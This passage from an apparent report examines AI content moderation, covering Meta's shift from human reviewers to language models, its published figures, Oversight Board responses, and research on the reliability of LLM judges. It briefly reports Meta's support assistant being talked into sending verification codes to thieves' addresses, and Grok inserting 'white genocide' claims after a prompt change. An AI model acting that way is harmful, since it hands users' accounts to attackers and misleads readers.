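People also disagree about what a rule means. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million actions by human and automated moderators of 24 Reddit communities over five years. In about one case in seven, different moderators made conflicting decisions. In 87 per cent of these disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually restoring something the bot had removed. The records end in November 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so they mainly show the faults of older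 tools such as keyword filters. The communities had also chosen to publish their records, and most dealt with political or controversial subjects.

The researchers then compared the decisions of recent language models with the moderators' final decisions in 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. The models did worse on the disputed cases, and they matched decisions to remove a comment more consistently than decisions to approve one. If a platform used the models to settle disputes, it would probably take down some comments that its experienced moderators would have restored.

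CoPE's training method avoids this problem by accepting only rules that people apply in nearly the same way. A platform can rewrite a vague rule until its readers agree on how to apply it, but the more precise wording may also ban jokes or quotations that a moderator would have allowed.

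## Replacing human reviewers and fact-checkers: what platforms report

Meta is giving language models much of the work its human reviewers used to do, and it reports that the models make fewer mistakes than people. Meta ran the tests itself and usually publishes the improvement without the totals. Some of its employees think the change is happening too fast.

### From a test to half of the review requests

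Meta loosened its enforcement in January 2025 to make fewer mistakes. It kept searching for illegal content and the most severe violations, but relied more on users to report lesser ones. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong, excluding large spam attacks. It reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, partly by switching off faulty automated systems and requiring more certainty before removing a post.

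Meta was experimenting separately with language models. It had trained some on its Community Standards, the rules that users must follow, and reported in May 2025 that it was beginning to see results "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", but it did not name the areas or give a number. It was already using the models to take posts out of the reviewers' queue when a model was highly confident that they broke no rule. This saved reviewers time, but a mistake would leave a harmful post up without human review.

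In December 2025, Meta described a test of language models on accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common tactic among scammers. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the newest models detected these accounts better than its existing automation and human reviewers did. The company expected to move to such models over the next few years.

Meta (2026) announced its full plan in March 2026 in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. It would use the new AI systems across its apps once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors. Meta wanted the models to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep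 changing their methods. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

Three months later the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with Meta's plans, that language models had taken over about half of human review requests, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) ("Meta reportedly replacing human reviewers with AI, large models already handle 50% of requests"). Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90 per cent by the end of the year.

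A review request is a post or advertisement that would otherwise go to a person, so the models were handling half of the reviewers' queue, not half of all moderation, most of which software already did. The 90 per cent refers to tasks, not jobs, and only for certain types of content. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) wrongly applies the figure to staff in its headline, although the article describes a share of tasks.

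Summaries of the report also give different dates for when the models reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, and 凤凰网科技 to 2026. The later date seems more likely because Meta was still describing its results as early tests in March 2026. If so, the company moved much faster than "the next few years" had suggested.

Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Two models can apply the same policy prompt differently, so good results with Gemini would not guarantee good results with Muse Spark. The press summaries don't specify which model produced the results that Meta gave the Financial Times.

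### What Meta's figures compare

The table lists Meta's main figures. The first row comes from the Financial Times report, and the others come from the March announcement.

| Meta's figure | The comparison | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| 13% fewer errors and 10% more violations found | Language models against human reviewers, in internal tests | The reviewers' own error rate, the kinds of error, the rules and languages, the number of posts |
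| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower | An AI system against Meta's review teams | Both mistake rates, and whether both sides judged the same posts |
| 5,000 scam attempts stopped a day | Attempts to steal login details that no review team had caught | The number of attempts missed and of harmless cases blocked |
| Over 80% fewer user reports of impersonation | Reports about the most impersonated celebrities, apparently before and after | The period, a control group, and the fakes that nobody reported |
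| 7% fewer views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations | Views before and after a wider test, apparently | The number of views, the length of the test, a control group |
| Coverage of languages spoken by 98% of people online | Earlier coverage of about 80 languages | Accuracy in each language |

The 13 per cent is a relative figure. If reviewers made 10 errors in every 100 decisions, the models would make 8.7, and if reviewers made 2, the models would make 1.74. The first case would affect five times as many posts as the second.

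Meta's figure also depends on what counts as an error. If it combines permitted posts that were removed with rule-breaking posts that were missed, the models could make fewer errors overall while removing more permitted posts. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 break a rule. They catch 1,600, miss 400 and wrongly remove 400 permitted posts, making 800 errors. The models find 10 per cent more violations, so they catch 1,760 and miss 240. If they make 13 per cent fewer errors in total, they make 696, of which 456 must be wrong removals, 56 more than the reviewers made. If "errors" means only wrong removals, the models catch more violations and wrongly remove fewer posts. The press summaries do not make clear which meaning Meta intended.

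The result for sexual solicitation is the most persuasive because it covers both sides of that trade-off for a single type of content. Moving the threshold would normally improve one figure and worsen the other, so a system that improves both has probably become better at telling violating posts from permitted ones. However, reviewers see only the posts in their queue, so an AI system that searched a larger pool could have found more violations without judging any single post better than a person would.

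Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, or about 436,000 a day, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The 5,000 scam attempts the new system catches each day are a small number by comparison, though the comparison is rough because these are attempts to steal passwords, not advertisements.

User reports measure impersonation only indirectly. They would fall if there were fewer fake accounts, but also if the remaining fakes became more convincing. Meta also chose the celebrities with the most impersonators, and the number of impersonators might have fallen somewhat anyway if the test began during a peak.

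Meta's 98 per cent figure is the share of internet users whose languages the system covers, and Meta gives no accuracy for any language. A system could reach that figure and still leave out thousands of small languages. The leaders of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, mistakenly described the announcement as covering 98 per cent of the languages spoken online.

Meta writes on its page about the transition that it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than current methods. This may mean that Meta treats the experts' answers as correct and requires the model to match them more often than ordinary reviewers and older classifiers do. In that case, "beyond human performance" would mean better than the typical reviewer, since a model can't outscore the experts whose answers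 define a perfect score.

### Precision and prevalence on the whole platform

Meta also publishes the precision (the share of removals that were correct) of its enforcement by people and software together. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 per cent for Facebook and about 92 per cent for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

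To produce these figures, people check samples of the content Meta acted on and decide whether it broke a rule. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may check the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The measurement covers most enforcement actions.

Meta's precision figures are the best published evidence that language models have not made moderation much worse. Precision held steady on Facebook, and probably rose on Instagram, while the models took over a large part of the review queue. But Meta does not publish separate figures for decisions by language models, older classifiers and people, so an improvement in one could hide a decline in another.

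About one in eleven removals on Facebook was still wrong. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta instead emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content, most of which nobody had considered removing. Meta counted "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content that quarter. If the total was 300 billion, up to 300 million could have been wrongly removed in those three months.

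Precision also doesn't account for the violations that Meta misses. When a language model wrongly clears a reported post from the review queue, the post stays up and never enters the sample used to calculate precision. To estimate the violating content that remains on its platforms, Meta uses prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules.

The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which would be a drop of more than a quarter. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The prevalence figure covers the whole platform rather than one selected test.

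However, Meta may have changed how it measures prevalence in the same period. In March 2026 it announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Such changes can alter the figure even if the amount of content stays the same. In 2025, Meta reported higher prevalence of several kinds of content and attributed this largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. If similar models now both remove nudity and measure how much is left, an image they fail to recognise could be missing from both counts. Meta has not published a comparison of the old and new methods on the same posts, which would show how much of the fall is real.

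A single fault in an automated system can also affect many decisions. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a short time in the last quarter of 2025. The company did not identify the system involved, so the bug may have been unrelated to language models. But a bad update to a model that handles half of the review queue could affect every decision it makes, while a careless reviewer affects only their own.

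### What employees say

Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast. One said that the models still removed or shadowbanned harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a quick rollout, according to The Decoder. heise also reports a complaint that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes.

These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they don't show that the models make more mistakes than the people they replace. Meta's own precision figures already imply that it wrongly removes many posts. But those figures may not cover the alleged shadowbanning, because Meta explains precision in terms of content it has removed. A harmless post that it merely shows to fewer people may not count as a mistake, and its author might not notice the reduced reach.

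The two sides also disagree about the motive. The Financial Times reported that the change could save Meta, which is spending heavily on AI, billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and points to quality. Social Media Today sees another commercial motive, since Meta may want to sell its models to other companies as a replacement for staff and needs to show that they work in its own business. These interests give Meta a reason to publish the favourable test results, though they don't make those results false.

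As part of the March announcement, Meta also launched an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and help people who were locked out of their accounts. By June, thieves had taken over about 20,000 Instagram accounts, many of them by asking the assistant to send verification codes to a different email address. Meta said it had fixed the problem. The episode shows that Meta gave a language model power over people's accounts before putting adequate checks in place, but it is little evidence of how accurately the models apply content rules, because the assistant does not moderate posts.

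### Contract reviewers

Contractors are losing work first, because Meta can let their contracts run out. Meta employs thousands of them and did not say in March how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

The largest documented cut came earlier and is less clearly connected with AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Telus International laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona who moderated content for Meta, equal to about 14 per cent of the 15,000 reviewers Meta has said it has worldwide. Telus attributed the layoffs to the end of its contract with Meta. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a minority union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel them. The union argues that the layoffs were retaliation for legal action that more than half of the workers had started over alleged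 pay discrimination based on language and origin. Meta had also cut back its proactive enforcement in 2025, which may have left less to review.

TikTok is making similar cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* ("TikTok and Meta dismantle their moderation teams in Europe"; Israel, 2026) describes layoffs in Ireland and Spain that affect hundreds of workers at the two companies. Both are turning to AI, but they are also moving some of the work to other countries. Layoffs are therefore a poor measure of how much work the models have taken over, since a reviewer laid off in Dublin or Barcelona may be replaced by one in another country.

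TikTok's published results have the same weakness as Meta's. Its researchers reported how much precision rose in the live test of its video cascade, but not the precision before or after the change.

Cutting human reviewers would mean fewer people spend their days looking at violent and sexual images, but many of them will lose their income. The cuts could also affect the models, because Meta trains them partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals. Models need new examples when slang changes or a conflict breaks out, and fewer reviewers will produce fewer of them. Meta plans to strengthen its own team of specialists, who could supply some, but it has not said how many people the team will have or which languages they will cover.

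MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* points out that contractors can also act as a check on the company. A reviewer can object to a bad instruction or tell a journalist about it, but a model will usually apply it, and only the people who run the system will know.

### The Oversight Board's view

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently and advise it on policy. The board's four co-chairs cautiously welcomed the plan a few days after the March announcement, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues. They thought the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, find more violations, spare reviewers from harmful material and improve moderation in languages that Meta has served badly.

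They also warned that language models can misread sarcasm, humour and coded language, carry biases, invent facts and fall behind events in a fast-moving crisis. A system that performs well on an average day could therefore fail in the first days of a war, when words take on new meanings and a wrong decision can do the most harm.

Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also wanted regular audits of real decisions, with people correcting the models and the company retraining them. These steps would supply much of what is missing from Meta's figures. For example, a claim that the models make 13 per cent fewer errors could be true on average even if they made more errors in Amharic or Burmese, and only results for each language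 would show that.

In October 2026 the board began a wider study of moderation with language models, intended to guide the whole industry. In its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the board said it would draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The board is therefore one of the few outside bodies that can examine the system directly, although confidentiality may limit what it can publish. It also asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers at moderation. By then, the models had taken over half of Meta's review requests.

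The Oversight Board's criticism of language models extends beyond Meta. In July it warned that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*).

The Oversight Board's influence over Meta is limited. Meta reports that it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore, so it does not show how many the company has put into practice.

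### From fact-checkers to Community Notes and Grok

In 2025, Meta dropped its outside fact-checkers in the United States and began testing Community Notes, in which users write short corrections or explanations and other users rate them. Meta took the idea from X, where a note normally appears under a post only if people who have tended to disagree with each other both rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to attach its opinions to the other side's posts.

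In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI programs could propose notes too. For example, if a widely shared photograph is said to show last week's flood, a program might find the same picture in a 2019 news report and draft a note linking to the report. Human raters would then decide whether the note appeared, as they do for notes written by people.

The arrangement is promising because a program can search for sources and draft a note in seconds, leaving raters only to judge the result. But if programs wrote ten times as many notes for the same number of raters, each note would get about a tenth of the attention. Raters might also approve a fluent note without opening the source it cites.

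X users can also ask Grok whether a post is true by tagging @grok in a reply. Grok answers in public, and no raters approve the answer first. A mistake therefore reaches readers at once, and it may look like an official verdict because X's own chatbot wrote it.

Grok's answers also depend on instructions that one company, its developer xAI, controls. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its prompt. A change to an AI note writer's prompt could produce equally bad drafts, but raters with different views would still have to approve them before readers saw them as notes.

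## How reliable language models are as judges

Meta's claim that its models make 13 per cent fewer errors than its reviewers depends on someone's decision about which verdicts were errors. Researchers face the same difficulty when they test a judge model, a language model that scores, compares or classifies content in place of a human rater. They measure how often it agrees with people, how often it repeats its own verdict on the same item, and whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Many of the most detailed experiments use news summaries, essays or chatbot answers instead of posts, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error a platform should expect than to the size of those errors.

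### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the model and a person give the same answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models matched human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time. Raw agreement misleads when violations are rare, because two raters who seldom flag anything will agree on nearly every item.

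Suppose two raters check the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 50, and 25 posts are flagged by both. They agree on 95 per cent of all posts, because they both flagged 25 and both passed 925. But they agree on only a third of the 75 posts that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

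If two raters each flagged 5 per cent of posts at random, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 95 per cent, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa even when neither answer is rare. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot answers. For every model, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 85 per cent and kappa of 0.51.

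Kappa falls when violations become rarer, even if the model is no worse at spotting them. The table shows several measures for the model from the earlier example, which finds 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted posts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's recall and its specificity, the share of permitted posts that it passes.

| Measure | Half of the posts break the rule | 0.5% of the posts break the rule |
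|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the correct labels | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 99% | 31% |

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a judge because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. It also gives a model that never flags anything a score of only 50 per cent, even though that model would judge 99.5 per cent of the posts in the last column correctly. But balanced accuracy doesn't show that more than two thirds of the flags in that column are wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures for a similar reason. The most useful numbers to publish are recall, the false positive rate and the share of violations in the sample, because a reader can calculate all the others from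 them.

### How much people disagree

These measures treat the human label as correct, although people often disagree about moderation. In the Bluesky study by Chou and colleagues, human judges agreed on 83 to 92 per cent of posts in the rudeness test. Bluesky had labelled about 40 per cent of those posts rude. If every rater flagged posts at that rate, they would agree on 52 per cent of posts by chance, so the human figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.65 to 0.83.

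Human judges disagree too. Alipour and colleagues examined conflicting decisions by Reddit moderators. In *RuleSafe-VL*, two experts worked through 450 of the benchmark's cases, and their scores against its final labels ranged from 83.5 to 92.5 across the tasks.

Human error limits how often an accurate model can agree with a single rater. Suppose each human rater is right about 90 per cent of posts and their mistakes are independent. Two raters would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of posts, so a model that agreed with a rater that often would be about as accurate as another person. A perfect model would agree with a rater on only 90 per cent, and a model that agreed more often would be repeating some of the rater's mistakes.

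Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether current models reach that level. The three researchers and 13 models each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the humans' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

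The models also had trouble with the same texts as the researchers. On the more reliable tasks, the average model matched the third researcher 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed about a text, and 66 per cent of the time when they disagreed.

Vague rules caused some of this disagreement. For one task, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and exceptions, which raised human agreement from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two small older ones did worse with the longer instructions. The researchers had no training for the tasks and avoided discussing hard cases, so a trained moderation team would probably agree more often and set a higher standard for the models.

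Agreement between models is a poor measure of how well they agree with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) asked 12 models to judge replies to hateful posts. In one kind of side-by-side comparison, the open model OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with human experts. It agreed more with another model than with the experts in 109 of 132 comparisons. A platform that used one model to check another's verdicts could therefore miss errors that both models make.

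### Judging one post alone or several together

X's reply scorer rates each reply separately from 0 to 3, and a model given a policy prompt judges each post separately. Other systems give a model several posts at once, for example to rank them. Which errors matter depends on the method a platform uses.

| Source of error | One post judged alone | Posts compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The order of the answer options can change the verdict | The order of the posts can change the winner |
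| Length | Possible, but the main experiment described here tested only comparisons | The longer text tends to win |
| Wording of the instruction | Can make the model stricter or more lenient | Can change which position in the prompt has the advantage |
| Use of the scale | Models differ in strictness, and a new version can shift every score | Matters little, because only the order counts |
| Overconfidence | Upsets the thresholds for removal and human review | Matters if software acts on how strongly the model prefers a post |

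The amount of computation also affects the choice. Comparing every pair among 1,500 candidate posts would take about 1.1 million comparisons for a single feed, while scoring each post alone takes 1,500 calls, and the platform can reuse the scores. A system can make fewer comparisons by using an efficient sorting algorithm or by giving the model a whole list, but the order of the posts can still affect the result.

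### Length and order

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judge models pick the better summary from each pair. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the time, although winners were only about 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then made the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. The typical difference was then about one word, and the longer summary won 57 per cent of the time.

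Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the facts, but the experiment had no human ratings to show how much. A similar preference on a social network would favour people who write long replies over people who make the same point in a sentence.

Order had a large effect on verdicts even when the summaries were of equal length. The researchers showed each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. If a judge chose the first summary both times, or the second both times, its verdicts contradicted each other. This happened in 24 per cent of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in as many as 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

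The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Moving the article from the start of the prompt to the end could switch their preference from the first summary to the second. The summaries in each pair were very similar in content. Posts in a feed usually differ much more, so order probably affects fewer choices there. It would matter most among posts of nearly equal merit, many of which compete for the same positions.

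Judges differ a lot in how much the order of the texts affects their choices. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test in which judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in only one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Zarei and colleagues found that judges' choices were rarely circular when they stayed the same after the swap. A judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in at most 1.7 per cent of the sets of three where every choice was consistent. However, only 117 to 365 of 800 sets met that condition, so judges gave no stable ranking for most sets.

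Order can also affect a model's verdict on a single post. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that rearranging the score levels in the instructions shifts the scores a model gives to a single text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a similar effect in moderation. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and test set. In four of them, the model's main type of error switched between flagging harmless content and missing harmful content.

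### Wording, strictness and new versions

Hu's main test used about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85 per cent of the harmless items and missed only 8 per cent of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10 per cent and missed 54 per cent. Both are small models from 2024 and 2025, and larger or newer ones did better. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, wrongly flagged 10 per cent and missed 19 per cent.

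Rewording the instructions without changing the order of the options had less effect in Hu's experiment. In 11 of 12 combinations, the model kept leaning toward the same kind of error, either wrong flags or misses. This gives a platform little assurance, because a model that usually flags too much can keep doing so while changing its verdicts on many individual posts.

Models that give scores also differ in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. All 12 models' marks had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. On English essays, the models' strictness differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1 per cent. Correlation doesn't reflect strictness, because it stays the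 same if a judge takes 100 points off every essay.

In the study of replies to hate speech, many models gave every reply the same score when they judged the replies one at a time. Identical scores can't help a platform decide which reply to show first.

Scores can also shift when a model is replaced by a newer version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies, and average strictness changed in every pair, by up to 133 points. If a platform demotes posts that score below 0.4 for quality, switching to a stricter version will make it demote more posts even though their quality is the same. Scores from X's reply scorer could shift in a similar way when it switches to its fallback model, which may be stricter or more lenient than the usual one.

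A platform can check for such shifts by having people score a fixed set of items and running every new model on it. In Sunkavalli's test, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes between versions. Adjusting each model's scores to match human marks on a set of essays cut the worst rate of wrongly failed students from 56 to 10 per cent. The adjustment corrected the models' overall strictness but not their disagreements about particular essays.

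### Repeated runs

A judge may also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement every time in 61 per cent of cases, and its alpha across runs was 0.56, well below the usual target of 0.8. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score 312 computer-generated tables three times each, and all three scores matched for 69 per cent of the tables.

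Yes-or-no moderation can be much steadier. Hu set the models to always choose the most probable answer, and the standard deviation of their error rates across three runs was at most 1.2 percentage points. Platforms can use the same setting, so two users who post the same joke are more likely to get the same verdict.

Averaging a model's scores over several calls reduces random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes in every run. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough to make a model's essay scores highly repeatable, but averaging more calls did not bring them closer to the human marks. Averaging can still raise recall, as it did for Liu and colleagues at Meta, because reducing random variation can improve the ranking of posts near a threshold.

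### Confidence that is too high

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in about 90 per cent of the cases where it is 90 per cent sure. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence greatly exceeded their accuracy. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main moderation test were also overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy ranging from 13 to 37 percentage points. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence was not consistently calibrated either.

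A model with a small gap can still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had one of the smallest gaps but missed more than half of the harmful items.

Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence by converting the model's probability into log-odds, dividing them by a number chosen from labelled examples, and converting the result back. The best number for Llama-3.1-8B was 9. If the model gave a post a 99.9 per cent chance of breaking a rule, the log-odds would be about 6.9. Dividing by 9 gives 0.77, or a probability of 68 per cent. A platform that removes posts above 95 per cent would remove this one before the correction but not after it. In Hu's test, the method cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

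Temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which posts are ranked, so it can't help the model tell violations from permitted posts. It also calibrates scores only for streams that resemble the labelled examples. Suppose half the posts in a test set break a rule, and 95 per cent of the posts with a score of 0.95 are violations. If only 0.5 per cent of live posts break the rule, and the model scores violations and permitted posts as it did in the test, only about 9 per cent of live posts with that score will be violations. Engineers therefore need to set removal thresholds using a sample of real traffic.

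A model's confidence can help a platform decide which cases to send to people. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17 to 8 per cent. OLMo's fell only from 32 to 25 per cent, because it often had high confidence in its wrong answers. No large platform could have people review half of its posts, but the same comparison would show whether a smaller review queue was catching the cases the model gets wrong.

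### Adding judges, swapping the order and asking for reasons

If one judge is unreliable, a platform could use several and follow the majority. This works best when they make different mistakes. Researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with this formula:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shopping and found that ρ was 0.36. The panel was therefore equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent judges. It still did better than any single member.

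*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent models would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

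Suppose each of three moderation models wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted posts, and a platform acts only when at least two flag the same post. If the models' errors were independent, the panel would wrongly flag about 0.03 per cent of permitted posts. If the errors had a correlation of 0.36, any two models would be wrong together on about 0.37 per cent, so the panel's rate would be at least that high. On a platform with 99.5 million permitted posts a day, the panel would wrongly flag about 30,000 posts a day with independent errors and at least 365,000 with correlated errors. Both figures are lower than the 995,000 that one model would wrongly flag.

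The simplest remedy for order bias in comparisons is to ask twice, swapping the order, and accept a winner only if it is the same both times. This takes twice as many queries, and when the verdicts differ, it reveals the bias but not which text is better. Zarei and colleagues also tried letting judges answer "equal" and having them analyse both summaries in writing before choosing. Either change alone sometimes made the verdicts less consistent, but together they reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent in all eight combinations of judge and prompt layout.

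The improvement came largely from ties. With both changes, the judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51 to 67 per cent of comparisons, and picked the same winner both times in only 9 to 29 per cent. A feed that used this method would need another signal, such as predicted engagement, to order most of the posts. The experiment measured only consistency, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with the winners.

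Reasoning before the label had a clearer effect in Hu's moderation test. The original Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85 per cent of harmless items and missed 8 per cent of harmful ones. For a version trained to reason before answering, those rates were 17 and 21 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 54 to 82 per cent, though the extra training may account for part of the gain. Because reasoning takes more computing, it suits the doubtful cases at the end of a cascade.

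### Correcting totals for known errors

A platform that knows how often its judge makes mistakes can correct its statistics. The observed flag rate combines correct flags and wrong ones:

Observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models:

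True rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a model with 90 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity flags 1.445 per cent of posts. Its false positive rate is 1 per cent, so the share of posts that should be flagged is (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. The uncorrected figure is nearly three times as high.

The corrected violation rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's errors. If people checked 1,000 permitted posts and found that the judge had wrongly flagged ten, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent, so the corrected violation rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.2 per cent. Checking 100,000 permitted posts would narrow the range for the corrected rate to about 0.43 to 0.57 per cent, before allowing for uncertainty about recall.

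*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With 40 per cent recall and a 30 per cent false positive rate, the formula divides by 0.1, so any error in the observed rate becomes ten times as large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in an automated service, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

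*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how many views go to posts that break its rules. The company writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, which distort the total more than missed violations do when violations are rare. People check a random part of each sample. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but corrects it when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate.

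The people who check the model also need to see a representative sample of posts. Dobi and colleagues measure what users saw, so a mistake on a post with a million views counts far more than one on a post with ten. They draw the checking sample in the same way as the main sample, because error rates measured on a convenient set of posts could be wrong for widely viewed ones. Meta's published prevalence figures also rely partly on AI, and outsiders could correct them for the model's errors in the same way if Meta published the model's recall and false positive rate.

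### Why a correct total leaves individual mistakes in place

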